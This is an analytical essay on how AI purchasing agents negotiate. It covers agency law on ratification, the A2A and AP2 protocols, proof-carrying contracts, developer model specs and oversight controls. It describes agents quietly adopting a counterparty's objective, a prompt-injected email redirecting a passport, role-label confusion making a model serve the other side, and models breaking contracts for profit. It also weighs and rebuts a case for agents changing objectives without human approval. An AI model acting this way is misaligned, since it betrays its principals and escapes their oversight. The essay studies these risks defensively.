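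How much this matters for the joint-surplus deal depends on whether the negotiators made one agreement or two. If they first agreed on 100,000 pairs at 8 cents and then separately agreed to pool their gains, the hospital can keep the gloves and reject the pooling. If the supplier offered 8 cents only on condition of pooling, the hospital must accept both or lose the price. A supplier that wants the hospital to accept a new objective therefore has reason to make a good price conditional on it.

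Timing matters because the power to ratify works like a free option. Suppose the hospital learns of the delay deal and says nothing for a week. If the price of the gloves rises to 8 cents, the hospital ratifies and is $1,000 better off than if it had to buy elsewhere. If the price falls to 6 cents, it refuses to ratify, buys elsewhere, and saves $1,000. The supplier thinks it has sold the gloves and may have turned other customers down.

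Under the Restatement, the hospital can no longer ratify once the supplier announces that it is withdrawing, or once circumstances have changed so much that holding the supplier to the deal would be unfair. DeMott describes different rules in other countries. In England, a later ratification binds the supplier even if it has already tried to withdraw. In Germany, the supplier can demand an answer, and two weeks' silence counts as a refusal. The commercial contract principles of UNIDROIT (2016), an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law, let the supplier set a reasonable deadline for ratification. If the supplier neither knew nor should have known that the agent lacked authority, it can also refuse to be bound at any time before ratification.

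These rules suit the delay deal, which has a price, a date and a time when the gloves are due. They are harder to apply to the joint-surplus deal, which may run for years. The hospital could let the pooling continue for a few months, work out who had gained, and only then decide whether its buyer had been entitled to agree to it. A deadline for the hospital's answer would help the supplier at least as much here as in an ordinary sale.

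### Ratifying by keeping the gloves

A principal can also ratify an agent's act without saying anything. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Daniel Harris concludes from fifteen Supreme Court cases that a principal who knows the material facts ratifies an act by approving it, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object.

That last proviso protects principals who use the goods in ignorance. In *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), a principal received and resold property before learning that the agent had exceeded instructions in buying it. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that this was not ratification. DeMott discusses a more recent case, *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled a client's car-accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers,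 and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court wasn't persuaded that he had clearly ratified it, since nothing in the fund's paperwork mentioned that accepting the money would do so.

If the purchasing officer had seen the terms of the delay deal, the hospital has probably ratified it once the gloves arrive on day 20 and the wards start using them. With the joint-surplus deal, the hospital may receive gloves and pay invoices for months while the agreement to pool gains sits unread in the buyer's files. Whether the hospital has ratified that agreement depends on what it knew or chose not to find out.

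The leading modern example is *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Debt collectors had repeatedly phoned a borrower on a number she never gave them. USA Funds, which owned her loan, hadn't hired the collectors itself, but its audits had found improper calling practices in several years. It recommended corrective action but didn't object when the same firms stayed on, and it continued to receive the loan payments. The court held that a reasonable jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the calls, either because it knew what was happening or because it knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated further. One of the three judges dissented on this point.

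Principals have no general duty to investigate their agents' conduct. North Carolina's pattern jury instruction, the UNC School of Government's *516.15 Agency*, imposes no such duty, but it lets jurors infer knowledge if a person of ordinary intelligence would have worked out the facts. An AI agent makes it harder to decide when to infer knowledge, because it can keep a complete record of every negotiation. Storing a million lines of transcript shouldn't by itself count as knowing what is in them. But if the hospital's agent kept paying 8 cents while rivals kept quoting 7.5, a court might well ask why nobody read the transcripts.

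### Material facts about a new objective

The buyer can report the material facts of the delay deal in one line: 7 cents a pair, with delivery in 20 days against a limit of ten. A buyer who reports only that the hospital has saved $1,500 hasn't given the purchasing officer enough information to ratify the deal. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Section 2314 of the California Civil Code allows a principal to rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

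It is less clear what an officer would have to know to ratify the joint-surplus deal. On one view, the officer needs only to read it, because the relevant facts are that two negotiators met and agreed to maximise their principals' combined gain. The officer does not know what the deal will cost, but a tenant signing a ten-year lease does not know its full cost either, and nobody says that the tenant lacked the facts.

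But a lease sets out what the tenant must do, while the joint-surplus deal sets a standard that the buyer will apply to choices nobody has listed yet. DeMott writes that consent to ratify is ineffective if it is open-ended or fails to specify the agent's conduct. Ratification by definition affirms a prior act, so it can probably cover the signing and any orders the buyer has already placed under the new aim. Permission to keep serving the supplier, however, is consent to future conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, so it has to meet a stricter test, which requires a specified type of transaction in the ordinary course of the job.

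Much about the new objective's effects can be known on the day of signing. The buyer will treat all prices between 7 and 9 cents as equally good and may turn down cheaper rivals. The supplier will presumably be the one reporting its own costs. These points would affect a purchasing officer's decision, but they aren't obvious from a sentence about creating value together. Because the agent is an AI, the hospital could also run last year's orders under both the old objective and the new one. If there were twelve orders like this one, the officer would learn how much of the $24,000 at stake on price would have gone to the supplier.

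The Ninth Circuit explains that a principal who knows it lacks the material facts and ratifies anyway is bound. A hospital officer who clicks "approve" on a long summary, knowing they haven't read it, has probably ratified the agent's deal with a supplier. This is fair to the supplier, which can't see what the officer read, but a legally valid approval may be weak evidence that the hospital wants its agent to have the new objective.

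Approval can't cure illegality either. A supplier that knowingly ratified the price-floor deal would only make itself answerable for a cartel.

### Keeping the final word

Ratification in the strict sense repairs an agent's mistake of acting without authority. In several fields, people avoid this mistake by authorizing negotiators to reach only a provisional deal. The other side knows from the start that the deal needs approval, so refusing it breaks no promise. People who propose that a human should approve an AI agent's deals usually have something closer to this arrangement in mind.

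The American Bar Association's model rules leave the decision whether to settle a case to the client, however much freedom the lawyer has over tactics. When one lawyer settles for several clients together, each must consent in writing after learning what the others will get. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 2006 that clients can't satisfy this rule by agreeing in advance to accept the majority's decision. A lawyer settling for several clients has divided loyalties, much like a buyer who has agreed to pursue a joint surplus, and the court wanted each client to see the actual settlement before consenting.

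Many unions put tentative contracts to a vote of their members. In September 2024 the leaders of the machinists' union at Boeing recommended a contract with raises of 25% over four years, and nearly 95% of those voting rejected it. The members turned down a second offer in October and accepted a third, with raises of 38%, in November. The leaders had been bargaining for these workers for months and still misjudged what the workers would accept.

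Treaties usually require a second step after signature, also called ratification. In 1996 the United States signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must meanwhile avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Two AI agents could follow a similar rule, with the supplier holding the gloves and the hospital pausing its search for other suppliers until the purchasing officer answers.

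Settlements and labour contracts mostly fix terms, so they resemble the delay deal more than the joint-surplus deal. Some treaties are closer to the joint-surplus deal. When Britain ratified its accession to the European Communities in 1972, it accepted shared aims and institutions whose later decisions no one could have listed. People evidently can approve an open-ended joint objective. But Parliament debated accession for months, voters got a referendum three years later, and Britain was able to leave in 2020. A purchasing officer asked to approve a pooled objective between two meetings has none of these safeguards, though an expiry date and a right to cancel would be easy to add.

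### Does any of this apply to software?

Under the Restatement of Agency, only a person can be an agent, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. The commentary describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. A program can't agree to serve, owes no duties and has no money to lose.

If the hospital's AI agent is just a tool, signing through it is the hospital's own act, much as if the purchasing officer had typed the acceptance. On the strictest version of this view, the delay deal binds the hospital at once, and no question of authority or ratification arises. The rules about human agents would protect the hospital more, because it could at least dispute whether the supplier reasonably believed the agent had authority.

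Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, accept that software is a tool but think agency law is useful as a list of problems for engineers to solve. The law disciplines human agents with lawsuits and lost pay, which don't deter a program. But developers can build a program that reports to its user and has little room to disobey, and the other systems it deals with can require proof of authorisation before they act. Desai and Riedl argue that developers should also train models to be loyal and to disclose information. In one example, a user asks for a record player for under $450. The agent pays $350 to a seller who opposes animal cruelty, although another seller has the identical model for $300, because training has given the agent the same values. The agent stays within the user's limit but spends $50 more than it needed to. This is the joint-surplus problem again, except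 that the competing aim came from the developer rather than a counterparty.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, is more pessimistic about loyalty. A human agent usually answers to one principal, but an AI model takes rules from the company that trains it, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user, whose rules often come last. Undivided loyalty to the user is therefore impossible unless someone removes the safeguards, and an assistant without them would break the law on request. The paper proposes treating the business that uses the software as the agent. If a literary agency called LitAI uses AI to pitch novels to publishers, for example, LitAI is the novelist's legal agent and should take full responsibility for what its software does. The paper concedes that providers often use their terms of service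 to limit this responsibility.

Both positions deny that the program is a legal agent, and both want a company or a person to answer for it. They differ over who owes the duty of loyalty, and the better answer seems to depend on who runs the system. If the hospital runs a model on its own computers with its own instructions, the tool view fits, and the hospital is mainly to blame for a bad deal. If it subscribes to a purchasing service, the provider looks a lot like a human broker. The hospital then has a natural complaint against the provider if the provider's software agrees to pool the hospital's gains with a supplier's, especially if the supplier is also the provider's customer.

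The rules on ratification apply to software agents better than the rules on loyalty do. Ratification depends on what the principal knew, what it accepted and what the counterparty could fairly rely on, all of which can be determined whether the negotiator was a person or a program. The rules also don't depend on deterring the agent.

Courts have so far decided little that bears directly on the authority of AI agents. Desai and Riedl discuss a 2024 case in which Air Canada refused a customer a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. They also note that Amazon has won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose AI agents shop on Amazon's site for users. That dispute is about access to the site, not whether the agents' purchases bind anyone. The Law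 Commission of England and Wales raised the possibility of legal personality for AI systems in a 2025 discussion paper but didn't recommend it. Desai and Riedl oppose the idea because companies could use it to avoid liability.

### Contracts that no human has read

Legislators have already addressed the simpler question of whether two machines can make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a human's review. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

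Under section 14, the hospital can't escape the joint-surplus deal merely by pointing out that nobody read the agreement. But the section leaves the contract's terms to the rest of the law, so the hospital could still argue that the agreement was too vague to enforce, or that the supplier knew it was a mistake. The drafters were also thinking of programs that match orders to price lists, which can't get another program to change its objectives.

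Singapore's Court of Appeal considered the question of mistake in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program had sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court held that the exchange had no right to reverse them. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended, mainly when writing the program. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules but would be of little help with a language model, since no programmer decided in advance how the supplier's agent would respond to a generous hospital.

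The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024 that fits such cases better, though it takes effect only where a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. Under an optional provision, however, the counterparty can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

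The delay deal would probably stand under this provision, because 20 days is an ordinary delivery time and the supplier had no way of knowing about the limit. The joint-surplus deal might not stand, because few hospitals would expect their purchasing software to weigh a supplier's profits, and a supplier whose agent suggested this could hardly claim to think otherwise. The hospital would have a much stronger case in both disputes if it had told the supplier beforehand what its agent could not agree to.

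## How limits are written into mandates, protocols and developers' rules

The hospital could write to its suppliers and list what its agent may not agree to, but an agent that contacts dozens of suppliers in an afternoon needs a list that software can read. Engineers call this a mandate. It records what the principal has approved the agent to do and within what limits. Two protocols (shared rules for how programs communicate) cover much of a purchase. Agents use Agent2Agent (A2A) to give each other work and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to pay for things. Google published both in 2025 and has since handed them to industry bodies.

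### Asking for a quote

A2A's developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). In this version, the supplier publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that describes what its agent can do and how to reach it. The hospital's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for 100,000 pairs of gloves within ten days. The supplier's agent then opens a task with an identification number and a state. The task goes from "submitted" to "working" and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected.

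The supplier's agent can also interrupt the task. If it needs to know whether the hospital accepts powdered gloves, it changes the task's state to "input required" and waits for a message with the same task number. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for programmers, describes this as a state in which the agent "requires additional user input to proceed", but the question goes to what A2A calls the client, which can be another agent acting for a user. The hospital's agent may itself reply that powdered gloves are fine, and the supplier can't tell whether the purchasing officer ever saw the question.

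This pause is also of little use for ratification, because the supplier's agent controls it. If that agent proposes that the two pool their gains, the hospital's agent is the one that should stop and consult its principal. As the client, it can't set a state that pauses the exchange. It can only withhold its reply, and it will do so only if the hospital's software or instructions require it.

A2A would allow all five test deals, since its messages can contain any text and it doesn't limit what agents agree to. It also doesn't reveal either agent's objective. Ghumare explains that the protocol treats the agents as opaque to each other, so neither sees the other's memory, tools or plans. Firms could write an extension, a standard way to attach extra data, in which each agent declares its objective, but the other side would have to trust that the declaration was true.

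The hospital shouldn't rely on the protocol for a record of the talks either. Under A2A, messages that the agents exchange before a task exists may never enter the task's history, and the agent doing the task, here the supplier's, decides which later ones to keep. The hospital should keep its own log in case it needs to find out how its agent came to share its gains.

### Signing for the order

Once the agents have agreed on the gloves, AP2 governs the purchase. Its current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the mandate in two. A Checkout Mandate shows the supplier that the agent may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate shows payment firms that it may pay for them. Both carry cryptographic signatures, so any later change can be detected.

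AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase in which a human approves the final order. Suppose the agents have settled on the price deal. The supplier signs a record of the order, including the $8,500 total, and the hospital's agent drafts both mandates from it. The agent then passes them to a trusted surface, a screen controlled by ordinary code, because a language model might misreport the terms. The purchasing officer reads the mandates there and consents, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. Both mandates include a value calculated from the supplier's record, which stops anyone from attaching the officer's approval to a different order.

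The agent then sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that holds the hospital's payment details. The provider checks the mandate and issues a token for the purchase. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the supplier, which compares the mandate with the order and starts the payment. The supplier's payment processor finally checks that the payment belongs to this order, and the agent receives signed receipts.

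An officer who doesn't want to wait for the talks to finish can sign an open mandate beforehand. It contains constraints on the eventual order instead of the order itself, and it names the agent's cryptographic key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says the agent must first repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the officer must confirm this before leaving. When the agent has an order that seems to fit, it signs a closed mandate with its own key and presents both mandates to the other firms, which check the order against the constraints.

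An open mandate gives the agent real power, so the protocol is designed to limit that power. AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and those in the documentation's examples last an hour. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the previous one, which should prevent it from buying the gloves twice.

If the supplier can't establish that the order satisfies a constraint, it returns an error, and the officer may then approve the order directly. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the supplier to treat any unrecognised constraint as failed. This is a sensible default, because a supplier that is confused about a constraint refuses the order or asks about it instead of making the sale.

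The supplier is an odd choice to check the hospital's constraints on the goods, though, since it wants to make the sale. The credential provider checks the payment constraints more independently, unless one company plays several of these roles, which AP2 permits. If a supplier ignores a constraint, the signed documents should at least make this easy to prove later.

The hospital's price ceiling goes in the Payment Mandate, which the supplier doesn't normally receive, so the agent can bargain without revealing it. A supplier that processes its own payments would see the ceiling, but only after agreeing on a price. The supplier could still use it in next month's talks.

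### What a mandate can express

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two constraints on an order, one listing acceptable merchants and the other listing acceptable items with their quantities. The *Payment Mandate* adds eight on the payment, covering the amount, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, the payee, the payment method, the service that initiates the payment, the payment date, and the link to a particular Checkout Mandate. The hospital can therefore specify 100,000 pairs for at most $9,000. It has no built-in way to require delivery within ten days, because the date constraint applies to the payment.

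| Deal | Officer signs constraints beforehand | Officer approves the final order |
|---|---|---|
| Price deal | Passes, at $8,500 | Officer sees the price |
| Shipment deal | Passes as one order, fails as two | Officer sees two deliveries if the order lists them |
| Delay deal | Passes, at $7,000 | Officer can refuse if the order shows the date |
| Joint-surplus deal | Passes | Officer sees gloves and a price, but not the new aim |
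| Price-floor deal | Passes, at 9 cents a pair | Officer sees a high price, but not the reason |

So the built-in constraints might stop only the harmless deal. If the supplier bills the two deliveries as separate orders of 50,000 pairs, neither matches the quantity in the mandate, and AP2 doesn't yet allow an agent to split a mandate between orders. The delay deal still goes through. Even an officer who approves the final order might miss the delay, because the protocol leaves others to decide what the order contains. The sample order in the documentation, for example, lists "Standard Shipping" and no date.

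The hospital can fix this by defining its own delivery constraint. AP2 lets anyone define a new constraint by giving it a unique name, a format and a method for checking it. A supplier whose software supports the hospital's constraint would refuse the order because 20 days exceeds the ten-day limit. Other suppliers' software would have to treat the constraint as failed, and the officer would probably hear about the order before it went ahead.

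The joint-surplus deal is harder to address. AP2 describes an open Checkout Mandate as capturing the user's "constraints and goals", but the built-in constraints only separate acceptable orders from unacceptable ones, without ranking the acceptable ones. Orders at 7 cents and 9 cents satisfy the mandate equally well, and an agent that maximises the joint surplus also rates them equally.

A better constraint, such as requiring the agent to attach three signed quotes and accept the cheapest, could get closer to the hospital's objective. The agent then couldn't pay its current supplier 8 cents if it had attached a rival's quote of 7.5 cents. But it would still choose whom to ask, so it could favour its current supplier by asking two expensive rivals. If the hospital named the suppliers to ask, the agent could give them different descriptions of the order. Each new constraint blocks one way of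 acting on the wrong objective but leaves others open.

Lowering the ceiling is cruder and probably more effective. With a limit of 8 cents instead of 9, at most $1,000 could move from the hospital to a supplier that breaks even at 7 cents, half as much as before. But the agent would have to come back to the officer, or go without gloves, whenever the best available price was 8.2 cents.

A mandate could also state the objective in words, such as "lowest price; the supplier's profit counts for nothing". AP2 allows people to define new types of mandate, so one could include such a statement, though a supplier couldn't check whether the agent was following it. The statement would still be useful to the hospital, because anyone who later compared the agent's rankings before and after a negotiation would have a signed record of what the officer had asked for, which is better evidence than the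 agent's own notes.

### Proving that each action is allowed

AP2's checks apply to purchases. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose checking every action an agent takes under an agreement before it happens. The parties write their contract in a formal language, with clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal that completes the job, and a rule, such as a deadline, for ending the contract if the goal isn't met. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds any money or documents the contract entrusts to it. The agent can affect the outside world only through the tools the contract lists.

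Before using a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the clauses will hold throughout, whatever the tool returns. The Airlock uses the contract, a model of what the tool can do, and what the agent can see to work out what the agent must prove. A small program then checks the proof step by step. If the proof is valid, the action goes ahead. If it isn't, the action doesn't go ahead and the agent receives only an error message. It can then repair the proof or try something else.

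This puts the hard work on the agent, since finding a proof can take a long search while checking one is easy. The parties also don't have to list every permitted action in advance. For example, if the contract sets a total budget, the agent can divide the money between payments in any way, as long as it proves each time that the payment and any possible fees keep the total within the budget.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the method with a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and send the family's passport only to the designated consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent then requests a rating, gets a 5, asks again, and gets the same recorded 5. Later,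 the agent receives an email instructing it to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that as well. The Airlock rejects both actions because the agent can't prove that they satisfy the clauses. It detects neither the commission nor the trick in the email. Once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the agency's €300 fee without asking the family.

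Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, provided that the proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly and the tool models are accurate. Some clauses need a judgment that no formula can supply, such as how good a hotel is. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", which may be a language model with a fixed prompt, and the contract treats its verdict as true. The protection for a family that wants a quiet hotel may therefore depend on such a model's ability to guess noise levels from photographs and reviews.

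For the glove order, a contract with clauses on quantity, price and promised delivery date would stop the delay deal, because no valid proof exists that 20 is at most ten. The price and shipment deals would pass. (A clause on the actual arrival date would be much harder to guarantee, as lorries break down.)

The joint-surplus deal would mostly pass too. If the travel agent finds two hotels that both have a rating of 8 and fit the budget, it can pick the one that pays a commission every time. Similarly, the hospital's agent could prove that 8.5 cents is below the ceiling while ignoring an offer of 7.5 cents. The hospital might add a clause against accepting new aims and appoint a language model as the expert to read each outgoing message. This would catch an agent that openly agreed to pool gains, but not one that was persuaded by the supplier's argument and began to act on it without saying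 so.

Ciliberto and colleagues admit that enforcing a contract's clauses "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". If the purchasing officer forgets to include the ten-day limit, the Airlock will enforce the rest of the contract and still let the agent sign the delay deal. They suggest that people reuse reviewed templates for common tasks, which should help prevent such omissions. But two suppliers could also bind their agents never to quote below 9 cents, so that neither could undercut the other. The method would then make the price-floor deal more reliable, at the hospital's expense.

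### What developers tell their models

Mandates and proofs limit what an agent can do. Developers also try to influence what it pursues, by publishing documents that describe how their models should behave and training the models to follow them.

The "No other objectives" section of OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025 version) allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from the Model Spec itself and from instructions the model should obey. The model must not adopt additional goals as ends in themselves. OpenAI's examples include self-preservation, gathering resources, and raising revenue for OpenAI. The rule plainly covers the supplier's profit too, though OpenAI doesn't list it, because an order to get the lowest price doesn't imply any concern for what the supplier earns. The model could still stay on good terms with the supplier as a means to better prices.

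The Model Spec also gives no authority to instructions in quoted text or tool outputs, unless someone with authority has told the model to follow them. For long tasks that a model does on its own, the Spec calls for an agreed scope, including which subgoals need a human's approval. That scope would be a natural place for the hospital to mention pooled gains.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution defines three kinds of principal that a model works for: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Another agent in a negotiation is normally none of these, so a model should treat that agent's instructions as information rather than orders. The constitution also says that a model in a negotiation should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. An agent that maximises the combined gain represents the supplier's interests, so the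 joint-surplus deal seems to conflict with this guidance unless a principal has asked for it.

The constitution also covers false claims of approval. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, the model should treat the message as a report that someone approved. So if the supplier's agent writes that the hospital's purchasing officer is happy with the new arrangement, the hospital's agent should check with the officer.

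Both companies therefore leave the decision about a new objective to the principal. The purchasing officer can tell the agent to share its gains with the supplier, which makes the joint surplus part of the agent's instructions. Neither document specifies how well the officer must understand the consequences before doing so.

A small labeling mistake could undermine this guidance. Developers usually label each piece of text a model reads with the role of whoever wrote it, and "user" means the person the model is helping. Google Cloud also lists "user" as a role in A2A, but there it marks any message from the client to the agent doing the task. When the hospital's agent asks for a quote, its message reaches the supplier's agent labeled "user". If the supplier's developer copies that label straight into the model's input, the model may mistake the hospital's agent for its own user and start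 serving the hospital instead of the supplier, without having been persuaded to.

Even without such mistakes, these documents only describe the behaviour developers want. Training makes that behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as shown when prompt injection succeeded in Curhan and Vaccaro's negotiation competition.

### When organisations should require approval

A hospital that uses agents also needs its own rules about when they must stop and ask. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for choosing those rules. The Gradient Institute prepared the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its main point is that the available controls depend on how much governance the agents share. A single organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may deploy agents under agreed rules,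 or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority.

The framework's controls include a principal's approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment, and cancellation windows, during which a party can withdraw from a deal it has made. The hospital can require its officer's approval in any setting, because its own software can hold the order back. A cancellation window must also bind the supplier. If both firms trade on a purchasing platform, the platform can write a 24-hour window into its rules for everyone. With an unknown supplier on the open internet, the hospital's agent would have to negotiate the window along with the price.

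These controls suit the delay deal well. The officer could learn the delivery date from a short summary and cancel within a day, before the supplier had packed anything. A short window also gives the hospital less time to see how prices move while it can still cancel for free.

The joint-surplus deal might trigger neither. It may not count as high-value, because it has no price, or as irreversible, because the hospital can revoke its agent's authority at almost any time. Each monthly glove order would stay below the agent's $10,000 ordering limit, but as much as $24,000 could go to the supplier over a year. A 24-hour cancellation window would close before the hospital saw the first order placed under the new aim. If the hospital wants to approve changes to its agent's objective, its rules have to list those changes as a separate reason for the agent to stop.

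Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives similar advice in its January 2026 framework for AI agents. It tells organisations to set checkpoints at which a human must approve an agent's next action, particularly high-stakes actions or irreversible ones such as payments. It also suggests checkpoints for unusual behaviour and for limits set by users, such as a maximum purchase. The checkpoint for unusual behaviour is the most likely to catch the joint-surplus deal, since purchasing agents don't normally start factoring in a supplier's profits. But something would first have to detect the change, and the orders themselves would look ordinary.

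### Who has to follow these rules

None of these texts is a law. The Singaporean framework is voluntary, and Reid and colleagues state that their report doesn't commit the Australian government to any course of action. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their documents for their own models and can revise them at any time. Microsoft's code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, is still a draft.

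A2A and AP2 contain many requirements in capital letters, but these apply only to firms that choose to use the protocols. AP2's requirements could become more binding. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as one starting point for specifications on purchases by agents. If card networks made the resulting standard a condition of accepting payments from agents, most merchants would have little choice but to comply.

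A mandate can also matter in court, even though it isn't a law, because an agent that shows its mandate to the supplier has given notice of its limits. This is true even of a signed statement that the agent may not take on the supplier's interests, though no software could check whether the agent was obeying it.

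## The case for letting agents change objectives by agreement

The hospital might be unwise to forbid its agent to take on any of the supplier's interests, if doing so would sometimes leave both of them better off. The case for letting agents agree on new objectives without asking anyone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some gains are open only to agents that can revise what they pursue.
2. An agent can tell when its principal would gain.
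3. The change harms nobody else.
4. So asking a human adds only delay.

Experiments on how well agents predict their principals' choices are relevant to the second premise, and evidence about pricing software is relevant to the third. But neither matters much if the first premise is false, because an agent that can get the same gains by changing prices, dates and payments doesn't need to change its objective.

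### Trading one issue for another

Suppose that next month the hospital is almost out of gloves. It rates fast delivery at 8 points and a low price at 2. The supplier has idle lorries and needs the money, so it rates a high price at 8 and a relaxed schedule at 2. If the agents split the difference on both issues, each side gets half of 8 plus half of 2, which is 5 points. If they trade, the hospital gets the fastest delivery, the supplier gets the highest price, and each side gets 8 points.

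Both agents can find this deal with each pursuing only its own interests. It also has the largest total, 16 points, so two agents that had switched to maximising the joint surplus would have chosen the same deal and gained nothing from the switch. Two copies of GPT-5 likewise found nearly all the available surplus in Zhu and colleagues' job-offer exercise, where objectives stayed fixed.

Sometimes the deal with the largest total leaves one side worse off than another deal would, but money can usually fix that. An agent maximising the joint surplus would turn down the rival quote of 7.5 cents and stay with the supplier charging 8. An agent that wants the lowest price can show the supplier that quote, and the supplier can then offer 7.4 cents and still make $400. The hospital stays with its supplier, as it would under the joint objective, but saves $600.

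A weakness of bargaining over terms is that it rewards concealment. Wyse and colleagues give the example of someone who would happily trade ten oranges for an apple but plays this down to get it for five. If the hospital's agent pretends to be in no hurry and the supplier's agent pretends that early delivery is a burden, they may split both issues and get 5 points each. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues note that this is why self-interested negotiators with private information generally can't reach efficient agreements.

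Two agents that both wanted the largest total would have no reason to bluff. This is probably the best argument for the first premise, but it works only if both agents switch, and neither can see the other's objective. Suppose the hospital's agent switches and reports its points honestly, while the supplier's agent keeps its old objective and claims that a relaxed schedule is worth 9 points to it instead of 2. The hospital's agent then concedes both issues, since 9 is more than 8 and 8 is more than 2. The supplier actually gets 10 points and the hospital gets none, so the total falls from 16 to 10.

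### Events that no contract foresees

Terms also can't cover events that nobody thought of. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some situations open. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare such contracts to the objectives people give AI systems, which have gaps for much the same reason. They argue that human contracts still work largely because law and shared customs fill the gaps.

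Suppose the hospital has signed a contract for a year of monthly orders, and in the fifth month a port closes. The supplier can fly the gloves in on time for an extra $2,000, or deliver them ten days late at no extra cost, in which case the hospital will spend $500 borrowing gloves from a neighbour. The contract sets a deadline but has no provision for port closures. Two agents with a joint objective would choose the late delivery at once, because it costs the pair $500 instead of $2,000. They could decide what to do in every other emergency the same way, without anyone having listed it in advance.

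Agents with separate objectives can get the same gain by making a new deal. The supplier might offer the hospital $1,000 to wait, which would leave the hospital $500 better off and the supplier $1,000 better off than if the supplier had to fly the gloves in. The hospital's agent can't accept this alone, because the deadline is one of its constraints, but a purchasing officer could decide in a minute. The joint objective saves that minute, but it costs the hospital $500 unless the agents have agreed how to compensate whichever side loses.

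Economists have studied a harder case, the hold-up problem, in which one side must spend money early and then depends on the other. Suppose the hospital could spend $3,000 on wall dispensers that fit only this supplier's gloves and would save it $5,000 over the years. Once they are installed, the supplier can raise its price, because the hospital would have to scrap the dispensers if it left. A hospital that expects this won't buy them, and the saving is lost. A five-year price cap, which is an ordinary term, would protect the hospital better than a supplier's agent that maximised the joint surplus. That agent would gain nothing by raising the price, but the supplier can give it new orders the day after the dispensers go up.

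Current agents are not very good at writing such terms. Sajja and colleagues had language models negotiate and then carry out catering contracts in a simulation where prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. When there was little uncertainty, the models mostly agreed on workable contracts that benefited both sides. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models reached such contracts, and a simple rule-based negotiator outperformed them. The models also left out contingency clauses unless the researchers asked for them, which suggests that a hospital could get a good part of the benefit by adding one line to its agent's instructions.

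The same models broke their contracts for profit in 16% to 90% of episodes with a cooperative partner. Instructions or penalties against this lowered the range to 2.8% to 13.1%, but also reduced profit significantly. An agent that breaks a written promise about deliveries is unlikely to keep a vaguer promise to share an aim.

### Paying for cooperation

Agents that can't trust each other's promises can back them with money. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied this with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In one simulation, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents all eat and soon run out of apples. In another, an ambulance approaches a merge behind a line of cars. Each moment of delay subtracts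 100 from the ambulance's reward and only 1 from a car's, but the cars have no reason of their own to let it through.

Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. An apple-eater can offer some of its reward for each piece of waste another agent removes, and an ambulance can offer some to the cars that stay behind it. Any agent can veto the contract. If all accept, the software transfers the reward automatically, and each agent still chooses its own actions.

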